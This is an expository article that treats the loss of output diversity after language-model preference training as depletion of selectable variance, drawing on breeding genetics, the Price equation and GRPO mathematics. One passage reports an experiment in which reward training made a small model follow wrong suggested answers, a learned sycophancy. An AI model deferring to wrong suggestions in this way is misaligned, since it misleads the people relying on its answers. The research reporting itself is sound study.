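# Loss of output diversity after preference training as depletion of selectable variance

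## Preference training, output diversity and the comparison with breeding

Language models trained on human or AI preferences usually give less varied answers than the models they started from. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled sixteen stories per prompt from several versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. By one measure, the untuned version produced about seven distinct kinds of story, while the fully trained assistant versions produced fewer than three. An AI judge preferred the assistant versions' stories more than 97% of the time.

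Breeders face a similar trade-off. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) quotes the statement that selection "requires a 'reservoir' of additive genetic variance", which is the part of a trait's variance that offspring inherit predictably. Selection also tends to reduce that variance. Preference training is a kind of selection too, and many models go through more selection afterwards. If preference training removes variation that a later round would have worked on, developers may get better answers now but smaller gains later.

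### The order of training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The model's policy, its probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, roughly follows the range of that text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate written example answers. Preference training next moves the policy towards outputs that people or AI judges prefer. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against tests. The RLHF Book associates supervised fine-tuning with format, preference training with style and subtle human preferences, and the final stage with performance on tasks with verifiable answers.

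The base model for the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase of pretraining. Fine-tuning then used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, preference training used about 200,000 pairs of answers, and the last stage used about 105,000 prompts.

This order is a convention. Olmo 3 also has variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning works even on checkpoints from early in pretraining. The stages are also not always distinct. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning run that mixes checkable tests, written rubrics and reward models fitted to human judgments. Preference training can hinder later training only where it comes before a stage that needs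 the lost variation, and developers have some choice over whether it does.

In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the preference data, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. They then adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

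averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs from the new policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one puts weight on outputs that the old one rarely gave. The strength $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the same formula for checkable rewards, with $r$ equal to 0 or 1. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Olmo 3's did in their last stage.

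Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. DPO is derived from the objective above, so $\beta$ plays the same role.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use for the last stage, compares several samples for one prompt. The model produces a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

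$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right. The mean reward is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and provide no training signal for that prompt. Reflection AI's engineers accounted for this when they trained Beam to decline questions beyond its knowledge. They scored sixteen answers to each candidate question and discarded every question whose answers all earned the same reward.

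Selectable variance is therefore the quantity that matters for such training. It is the variance, across the outputs a policy gives for a prompt, in the reward that later training will use.

### Measuring diversity

Researchers rarely measure selectable variance directly. They mostly use general measures of output diversity (how much repeated outputs for one prompt differ in wording, meaning or stance) and one measure of success over repeated attempts.

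| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum p\log p$, over the next token or over whole outputs | 0 when one outcome has all the probability |
| Distinct n-grams | Different runs of n tokens, as a share of all such runs in a set of outputs | Low when the same phrases recur |
| Embedding distance | Convert each output to a vector representing its meaning, then average the cosine distance over pairs | Near 0 when all the outputs mean the same |
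| Vendi score | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the outputs' normalised similarity matrix | An effective number of distinct outputs, from 1 up to the number sampled |
| Pass@k | Chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct | Climbs with k where correct answers are present but rare |

Measures of diversity can disagree. On open-ended tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training maintained or widened the range of wording but reduced embedding distance, meaning that the outputs became more similar in meaning though not in wording. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of token-by-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Diversity also depends on sampling settings, above all temperature.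 Values above 1 flatten next-token probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is a different measure and closer to what reinforcement learning needs. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With sixteen attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores close to 100%. Comparing attempts within a group gives no training signal for the first model, because every group is all right or all wrong, but it gives plenty for the second.

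Diversity within a prompt is also separate from diversity across prompts. A model could give one fixed answer to each question and still give very different answers to different questions. Its answers could also drift to the same tone and theme whatever the question. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity. Variation within a prompt matters most for the comparison with breeding, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

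### How "mode collapse" entered the discussion

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on one or a few kinds of output. The term came into wide use for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post of November 2022. In it, janus (2022) borrowed the term from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model in which the fault is common.

The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an untuned GPT-3 model. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 returned almost the same noncommittal paragraph every time, often with more than 99% probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 concentrated it heavily on 97. When janus rewrote the middle of an answer, the continuation often returned to the original closing sentence.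 Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the model produced incoherent text before it produced other sensible answers.

janus first attributed all this to RLHF. Within days, on 19 November 2022, came a correction: several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The observations stood, but the cause in the original title did not. Two secondhand examples in the post did involve optimisation against a reward model. One was an OpenAI summarisation policy that had settled into a single template, typos included. The other was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a policy trained too hard for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party.

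A reply of March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones, and the reply suggested that the KL penalty keeps entropy near its starting level. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had since shown RLHF lowering entropy on some tasks. One commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a story can have many possible next words at every step and still end at the wedding. The commenter proposed embedding distance instead, but the reply's author had already tried it and abandoned it because it put similar completions far apart.

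The posts rely on a few prompts, models that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and training details that outsiders had to guess. Evidence from models with published checkpoints at every stage, such as Olmo 3, is much stronger. People now use "mode collapse" for the narrowing of outputs after any kind of post-training, as Gwern does in the undated overview *Generative AI mode collapse*.

### The argument in four premises

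Put as an argument, the comparison with breeding runs as follows.

1. Preference training narrows what a model samples.
2. The narrowing includes variance in qualities that later training will reward.
3. Later training can strengthen only what the model samples.
4. The lost variance is not easily put back.

If all four hold, preference training limits the training that follows it. They are not equally secure.

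The claim that preference training narrows outputs has the most direct support. For example, Murthy and two co-authors (2024) found that preference-trained models generally showed less conceptual diversity than models with instruction tuning alone. It is less clear how much of the total loss comes from preference training, since supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO did in Olmo 3.

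The premise about later rewards is easier to overlook and probably harder to establish. A model that stops making arithmetic mistakes has lost diversity, but this is an improvement. Ten wordings of one correct proof differ on any measure of text but earn the same reward. The loss of diversity matters only if it removes differences that would have affected the later reward, and developers collecting preferences may not yet know what that reward will be.

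The mechanics of group comparison give some support to the claim that training strengthens only what the model samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes how probability concentrates, the answers in each group become alike, their rewards converge, and learning then stalls. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) notes that, in a simple simulated policy, a trait that no available output shows can neither rise nor fall, however well it would correlate with reward. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours already learned in pretraining. Still, "only" is too strong if taken literally, because all of a neural network's outputs depend on shared weights, so an update that favours one answer can also raise the probability of others that were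 never sampled.

How hard it is to restore the lost variance depends on who is trying and what tools they have. According to Gwern's overview, temperature becomes useless after post-training, and janus's small test points the same way, though neither amounts to a measurement. Developers can also retrain the model. Beam's starting policy rarely declined to answer, so Reflection AI first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess, and then rewarded the behaviour. This worked because the engineers knew what was missing, so the same approach may not help with variation whose loss nobody has noticed.

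No single author seems to have stated the whole comparison, in which preference training is a round of selection that uses up variance a later round needs. The comparison combines results from separate literatures. Reflection AI comes closest, writing in a passage inspired by population genetics that under GRPO, reward "climbs with the spread that remains". With one constant fitted on a single run, that rule predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction from pass@k alone. However, the passage is about how far reinforcement learning will improve a given checkpoint, and does not cover whether earlier preference training had reduced the spread.

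Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait, for language models. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that reinforcement learning with verified rewards is a genuine process of variation and selective retention, and considers whether models produce new knowledge. The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens training to dog breeding because people choose what to reward in both cases. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats successive generations of models as a population, in which a loss that reaches every member is permanent unless members can recombine.

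In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the concept of additive genetic variance to image generators retrained repeatedly on their own pictures. Their result complicates any simple account of depletion, because selection in their model does not exhaust the variance, which settles at a constant level while the average trait keeps changing. This happens because they assume that all variation among the selected images, including chance differences, becomes heritable in the next round, so noise keeps replenishing the variance.

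## Selectable variance in breeding and evolution

Animals and plants, unlike the image generators in Yoon and colleagues' model, pass on only part of what makes them differ. A hen may be heavy because of her genes, because she ate well as a chick, or because of a particular combination of genes that her offspring will not receive whole. Breeders therefore divide a trait's variance into parts and use only the part that parents pass on to predict the results of selection.

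### Heritability and the breeder's equation

The phenotypic variance, $V_P$, is the variance of the trait as measured across a population. In the simplest case it is a sum:

$$V_P=V_A+V_D+V_I+V_E$$

$V_E$ is the variance due to the environment, and the other terms are genetic. $V_D$ (dominance) comes from interactions between an individual's two copies of the same gene, and $V_I$ (epistasis) from interactions between different genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up many of these combinations, so offspring do not reliably inherit their effects. $V_A$, the additive genetic variance, comes from the average effect of each gene variant. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines it as the variance of breeding values. An animal's breeding value is the expected performance of its offspring. Heritability is the additive share of the total variance, $h^2=V_A/V_P$.

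Genetic variance in a trait is different from genetic diversity. As Labroo, Studer and Rutkoski (2021) point out in *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, even the most genetically diverse lines in a population have no genetic variance in a trait if they all have the same value for it. Closely related lines that differ in a single gene can have high variance in the trait. Output diversity and selectable variance differ in a similar way in a language model.

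The breeder's equation predicts the response to selection, $R$, which is the change in the population's average after one generation:

$$R=h^2S$$

$S$ is the selection differential, the chosen parents' average minus the population average. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015) reports a heritability of 0.30 for the eight-week weight of the chickens that founded one long experiment. A breeder who chose parents averaging 100 g above that flock's average could expect their offspring to average about 30 g above it. With a heritability of 0.03, the same choice of parents would gain 3 g.

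The prediction requires no knowledge of the genes involved, as Hill (2012) notes in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. But it strictly holds for only one generation, because selection changes the frequencies of gene variants and so changes $V_A$. For longer predictions, breeders often use the infinitesimal model, which assumes infinitely many genes, each with an infinitesimal effect. Selection then barely changes the frequency of any one variant or the variance at each gene. Hill calls the model biologically unrealistic, but it fits the large genetic gains in American dairy cattle well. How quickly selection uses up variance therefore depends heavily on how many genes affect the trait.

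### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation describes selection without assuming anything about genes. In the version given by Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, type $i$ makes up a fraction $q_i$ of the population and has trait value $z_i$. Its descendants make up a fraction $q_i'$ of the next generation and have average trait value $z_i'$. The relative fitness of the type is $w_i=q_i'/q_i$. The change in the population's average is then

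$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i(q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

Because $q_i'-q_i=q_i(w_i-1)$ and average relative fitness is 1, the first sum equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is the part due to selection. The second sum covers differences between parents and their offspring.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall, half are 14 cm, and the taller half produce three quarters of the offspring. Relative fitness is 0.5 for the short plants and 1.5 for the tall ones, so the covariance between fitness and height is 1 cm. If offspring match their parents, average height rises from 12 cm to 13 cm. If the offspring of tall plants reach only 13 cm, because good soil added to their parents' height, the second term of the Price equation is −0.75 cm and the average rises by 0.25 cm. In the breeder's equation, heritability accounts for this imperfect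 inheritance.

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Many biologists took this to mean the total change in fitness, but George Price argued that Fisher meant only the part due to natural selection, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* recounts. The Price equation shows the difference when the trait $z$ is relative fitness. The covariance term is then $\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which is never negative. But average relative fitness is always 1, so the second term must be $-\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which reflects the stronger competition that the descendants of better competitors face.

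Fisher's theorem gives selection's contribution to the change in mean fitness at a given moment. It does not guarantee that a population will become better adapted overall or predict how long the variance will last.

### What happens to variance as a gene variant spreads

Take a gene with two variants, where each copy of the favoured one adds the same amount, $a$, to the trait. If the favoured variant has frequency $p$ and mating is random, the gene contributes

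$$V_A=2p(1-p)a^2$$

The Lande equation, $R=V_A\beta$, is another form of the breeder's equation. The selection gradient $\beta$ measures how steeply fitness rises with the trait. If the gradient stays constant, the response from this gene is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

| Frequency of favoured variant | $p(1-p)$ | Response, relative to $p=0.5$ | Gain still available, relative to $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
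| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.99$ the variance falls about 25-fold, and the response to selection falls with it. A breeder whose aim stays the same has lost little, because 98% of the gain available at $p=0.5$ has already been made. But if the breeder now prefers the other variant, that variant makes up only 1% of copies, and progress towards it starts 25 times more slowly than it would have from an even split. Once the originally favoured variant reaches fixation (a frequency of 1), selection alone cannot bring the other one back.

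Selection can also increase variance. A favourable variant that rises from 1% to 50% contributes 25 times as much variance as before. Hill explains that when many genes affect a trait, rare variants that are becoming more common can largely make up for the variance lost as common ones approach fixation. Selection on many genes can therefore produce a large response while the total variance changes slowly.

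### Variance in the direction of selection

Selection usually acts on several traits at once, and a population can have plenty of variance in each trait but very little in the combination that selection favours. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) sets out the standard treatment, which replaces the single variance $V_A$ with a matrix $\mathbf G$. The diagonal of $\mathbf G$ contains the additive variance of each trait, and the other entries are the covariances between traits. The response to selection is $\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}=\mathbf G\boldsymbol\beta$.

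As an invented example, suppose milk yield and fertility in a herd each have an additive variance of 1, but genes that raise one tend to lower the other, with a covariance of −0.9. A breeder selects equally for more of both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each trait improves by 0.1, a tenth of what it would gain if the covariance were zero. Equally strong selection for more milk and lower fertility would shift each trait by 1.9. Biologists look at the eigenvectors of $\mathbf G$, which are combinations of traits that vary independently of one another, because measuring the traits one at a time would not reveal the problem. The combination with the most variance is called the "genetic line of least resistance", and a population can hardly evolve along a combination whose variance is close to zero.

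Female fruit flies choose mates partly by the blend of scent compounds, called cuticular hydrocarbons, in the male's waxy coating. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* (Steiger and Stökl, 2014) reviews studies that estimated which blends females preferred and how much additive variance males had in each compound. Males had ample variance overall, but it lay about 75 degrees from the direction of female preference in *Drosophila serrata* and about 88 degrees, almost a right angle, in *D. bunnanda*. The review concludes that female choice had depleted the variance in the preferred blends, and that further evolution would be slow.

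Depletion is a reasonable explanation for the angle, but a measurement at one time cannot show how the angle arose. In *D. simulans* the angle was only 19 to 30 degrees, so persistent mate choice does not always have this effect. Hill also warns that sampling error alone can make some combinations of traits appear to have no variance.

Variance that selection does not act on may become useful later. *D. serrata* females placed in new environments changed their preferences, and some previously unattractive compounds became more attractive. A population with little variance for its present selection pressure may thus have plenty for the next one. It could equally have too little, if earlier selection used up the variance needed in the new environment.

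### Testing exhaustion on long experiments

Some long-term selection experiments have stopped producing further change, but often while the selected trait still had genetic variance. This suggests that selection does not routinely exhaust the variance it acts on.

Since 1896, breeders in Illinois have selected separate lines of maize for high and low oil and protein content in the kernel, one generation a year. According to Hill, the high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations. The low lines reached a plateau, but the low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and the low-protein line had presumably reached the minimum for a viable seed. Breeders also reversed the direction of selection in some of the oil lines, and Hill cites the results as evidence that such a reversal can work. The high-oil and low-oil lines had therefore kept usable variation in oil content even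 as they diverged widely.

The number of genes involved helps to explain why. Researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70 and let the descendants mate at random for ten generations, which separated genes that had been inherited together. They estimated that about 50 regions of the genome had contributed to the response. The lines' oil content differed by 17 percentage points, and no region accounted for more than about 0.3 points. Most of the response came from variation already present in the founders, called standing variation, although some must have come from later mutations.

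The Virginia chicken lines show more clearly how much variance selection uses. In 1957 researchers crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens, then bred one line for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. By generation 40 the lines averaged 1,412 g and 170 g, roughly an eightfold difference, and by generation 57 the difference was sixteenfold.

Sheng and colleagues tested 99 genome regions where the two lines had become fixed, or nearly fixed, for different variants, using 825 birds descended from a cross between the lines at generation 40. Sixteen regions affected weight, at a threshold that allows for about one false positive in five. None changed weight by more than 29 g per copy. Together, the sixteen regions explained at least 40% of the difference between the lines and about half of the additive variance among the crossbred birds.

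The researchers conclude from this that fixation used up about half of the additive variance over 40 generations, without exhausting the standing variation. This is the clearest case of depletion among these experiments, since most of the variation in those regions was no longer available to either line. The figure is uncertain because nobody had kept samples from before generation 40. Estimates of how much of the founders' variance these regions held range from 50% to 92%, depending on the assumed starting frequencies.

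The low line did reach a plateau, for reasons the researchers describe as essentially physiological. The birds had become very small, and some had so little appetite that they never reached sexual maturity. Birds in the high line overate, and from generation 18 their keepers restricted their feed so that they could still reproduce.

Opposing selection of this sort can stop a response early. Steiger and Stökl describe an experiment in which Hine and colleagues bred *D. serrata* males for the blend of scents that females preferred. The blend shifted as intended and the males mated more successfully, but progress stopped after seven generations. Genetic variance had increased by then, so depletion was not the cause. When the experimenters stopped selecting, the flies lost about half of the gain within five generations, which suggests that natural selection had been acting against the attractive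 males.

In *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment reveals temporally heterogeneous trajectories*, Orozco-terWengel, Kapun and colleagues (2012) tracked individual variants in three populations of about 1,000 flies. They founded the populations from a Portuguese sample, kept them at temperatures alternating between 18 °C and 28 °C, and sequenced pooled DNA at the start, middle and end of 37 generations. Among the 2,000 variants with the clearest early changes, the median shift in frequency was 0.28 over the first 15 generations and 0.027 over the rest, yet only 2.1% had reached fixation by the end. A largely separate set of variants kept rising in frequency throughout.

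The researchers rule out loss of additive variance as a limit on the response, because most of the selected variants were still present in both forms. This conclusion may be too strong, because one explanation they favour is that flies with one copy of each form do best. Both forms can then persist at a balance where an increase in either would not improve average fitness, and the gene still varies but contributes no additive variance in fitness. The experiment shows that a plateau need not mean fixation, but it did not measure how much the flies could still respond to a new selection pressure.

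### Standing variation and new mutation

The other experiments began with varied founders, but Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010), in *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, began with two commercial inbred lines of maize, whose plants should have been almost identical genetically. In each line they bred from the ten earliest-flowering plants and, separately, from the ten latest, always by self-fertilisation. After seven generations, three of the four populations had responded. The late populations flowered later each year, by about 0.4 days in one line and about a day in the other.

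Part of the faster response came from a single leftover variant. Of 31 plants tested from the original seed, one carried one copy, a frequency of 0.016, which was too rare to contribute much to the initial variance. Seven generations later, the variant's frequency in the late population was 0.67, and it explained 35% of the variation in flowering time there, making it the most important variant found.

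To test whether leftover variation alone could explain the response, the researchers simulated the experiment without new mutations. The simulated populations usually ran short of variation early, often after two generations, while most of the real ones kept responding at a steady rate. The best-fitting model combined standing variation with new mutations (or heritable changes that don't alter the DNA sequence) that added heritability of 0.013 to 0.025 per generation. Hill gives about 0.001 as typical across many traits and species, so the maize estimate is very high, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. Many simulations without mutation also matched the size of the real response, but seldom its steadiness. The main evidence for rapid mutation is therefore that the response stayed steady over a few generations.

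The same group followed the plants to generation 16 in Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*. The early-flowering families kept responding. Most of the late-flowering families stopped after generation 7 because their latest plants had reduced fertility and did not contribute to the next generation. These families still had genetic variance. Yet the researchers found only a few dozen places in the genome where the plants differed. They suggest that a few variants could support a long response if their effects changed as the rest of the genome changed.

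Mutation usually adds variance at a rate of 0.001 per generation, so it takes a long time to replace what selection removes. Small populations also lose variants by chance. Geneticists measure this loss with the effective population size, $N_e$, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Under the infinitesimal model, the total response from standing variation is $2N_e$ times the response in an early generation. Durand and colleagues give an effective size of around 35 for the Virginia chickens, which would imply a total response about 70 times that of an early generation. If mutations had no effect on fitness, losses by chance and gains from mutation would balance at $V_A=2N_eV_m$, where $V_m$ is the variance that mutation adds each generation. An effective size of 250 would then maintain a heritability of one third. Hill notes that real populations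 do not follow this rule closely, because many mutations are harmful.

Commercial chickens illustrate that a loss of general diversity may be a poor predictor of future progress. They have lost about half of the gene variants found in their presumed wild ancestor, the Red Jungle Fowl, mostly early in domestication. Yet the heritability of body weight has stayed near 25%, and weight at eight weeks rose about fivefold between 1957 and 2001, with genetic change accounting for at least 80% of the difference. New variation is also plentiful, though useful mutations are hard to find. Farmers raise more than 40 billion chickens a year, enough by Hill's estimate for over 50 new mutations at every site in the genome.

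These cases separate three questions that the word "depletion" tends to conflate: how much variance the trait has, which direction that variance lies in relative to the next round of selection, and how fast new variance arrives. The Virginia chickens lost about half of their variance and kept responding to selection, while *D. bunnanda* had ample variance, but nearly all of it was in directions that female choice did not favour. The inbred maize had almost no variance to begin with, and its progress depended on rare leftover variation and probably on new mutations.

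## The same quantity in a language model

A language model has no offspring, but training on a reward changes how often it gives each answer, much as selection changes how common each gene variant is. The trait under selection is the reward itself. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and the reward $r$ that later training will use, the selectable variance is

$$V(x)=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

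The variance in reward equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independently sampled answers. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the same factor that appears for a gene with two variants.

The definition leaves out differences in score between prompts, and it should also leave out scoring noise. A human or AI judge may give the same answer different scores on different days. This noise adds to the spread of scores without making any answer better, as a good summer adds to the spread of plant heights. So for a noisy judge, $r(x,y)$ should be the average score that answer $y$ would receive.

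### Reweighting a policy by reward

Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y')}}$$

The number $\eta$ is the strength of selection. The exponential form is a natural choice because the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective has it, with $\eta=1/\beta$. Differentiating the logarithm of $\pi_\eta$ gives

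$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\bar r_\eta$$

where $\bar r_\eta$ is the average reward under $\pi_\eta$. An answer gains probability if its reward is above average and loses it otherwise. Now take any other measurable quality of an answer, $s(x,y)$, such as its length or politeness. Its average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[s]=\sum_y \pi_\eta(y\mid x)\left(r(x,y)-\bar r_\eta\right)s(x,y)=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r,s)$$

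Putting $s=r$ gives $d\bar r_\eta/d\eta=\mathrm{Var}_\eta(r)$. The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is Fisher's theorem with $\eta$ in place of time. The average of every other quality changes at a rate equal to that quality's covariance with the reward, as traits do under the matrix $\mathbf G$.

The starting variance gives only the initial rate of improvement. The total gain is the sum of the variance over the whole path, which changes as the model improves. A model that succeeds 1% of the time starts with a variance of 0.0099, but its success rate reaches 50% at $\eta\approx4.6$, where the variance peaks at 0.25, and 99% at $\eta\approx9.2$. A model with low starting variance can therefore still improve a lot if good answers exist and selection is strong enough.

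Real training steps do not follow this formula exactly, so Soubki and colleagues measure what each step did. They write $\omega$ for the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, which corresponds to relative fitness. The average of any quality $s$ that belongs to the text itself changes by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$. The Price equation's second term is zero for such qualities, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The term can matter for qualities inside the network, since training may change how the model represents them.

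The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. Training rewarded only correct answers, and the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, although nobody had rewarded agreement. The covariance estimates closely tracked this change. Since the equation is an identity once $\omega$ is known, the match shows that a modest number of samples can estimate the covariance, not that anyone could have predicted the outcome before training. More important for the comparison with breeding, a round of training on one reward can change a quality that a later reward will target.

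### The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient

Evolutionary game theory describes selection in continuous time with the replicator equation:

$$\dot\pi(y)=\pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

Here $\dot\pi(y)$ is the rate of change of the share of the population using strategy $y$. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that drawing a random individual from a population where each individual uses a fixed strategy is the same as drawing a random action from one policy whose probabilities equal the population shares, so the equation can describe a single learner as well as a population.

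Whether a learner follows it depends on the type of gradient. Take the simplest policy, a table with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ (a logit) for each answer, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The ordinary gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

The natural gradient gives the steepest improvement for a given change in the policy, measured by KL divergence, whereas the ordinary gradient does so for a given change in the parameters. It equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax table is $F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}$. Multiplying $F$ by the list of advantages $r(y)-\bar r$ gives the ordinary gradient above, so the natural gradient is the list of advantages. Each logit then moves at the rate $r(y)-\bar r$, and the probabilities obey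 the replicator equation. Solving that equation gives the exponential reweighting of the previous section, with training time as $\eta$.

The ordinary gradient instead moves each logit at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains that the extra factor of $\pi(y)$ makes the logits of rare answers change more slowly. Suppose there are two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the model gives the rewarded one with probability $p$. The gap between their logits then grows at the rate $2p(1-p)$, so $p$ rises at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2$, compared with $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation.

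| Success probability | Rate, natural gradient | Rate, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural | Time to reach 50%, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000002 | 6.9 | 506 |

At $p=0.01$ the ordinary gradient is about 50 times slower than the natural gradient. The units of time depend on the learning rate, so the trend down each column is more informative than the ratio between columns. Making the good answer ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to the natural gradient's time but multiplies the ordinary gradient's time by almost ten.

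Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect in a game where the reward changes partway through. A player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails, and the opponent chooses heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the player's shortfall compared with the best single choice in hindsight. Under the ordinary gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third option that always lost, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm called Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, kept regret nearly constant. Both learners received the payoff of every option, so the delay came from the update rule. The ordinary gradient had driven "tails" to a low probability and was slow to raise it again. The comparison with breeding concerns the same sequence of selection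 for one goal and then another, though a three-option game is a very small model of it.

The natural gradient is seldom a practical remedy because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. Sampling is also a problem, because a rare answer seldom appears among the samples, and an update that gives it full weight must multiply its effect by $1/\pi(y)$ when it does. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels in the ordinary gradient but remains in the replicator version, which makes the replicator updates noisier.

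GRPO partly corrects for this because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In very large groups, this would raise the rate at $p=0.01$ from about 0.0002 to about 0.002. But at practical group sizes, most groups at $p=0.01$ contain no successes.

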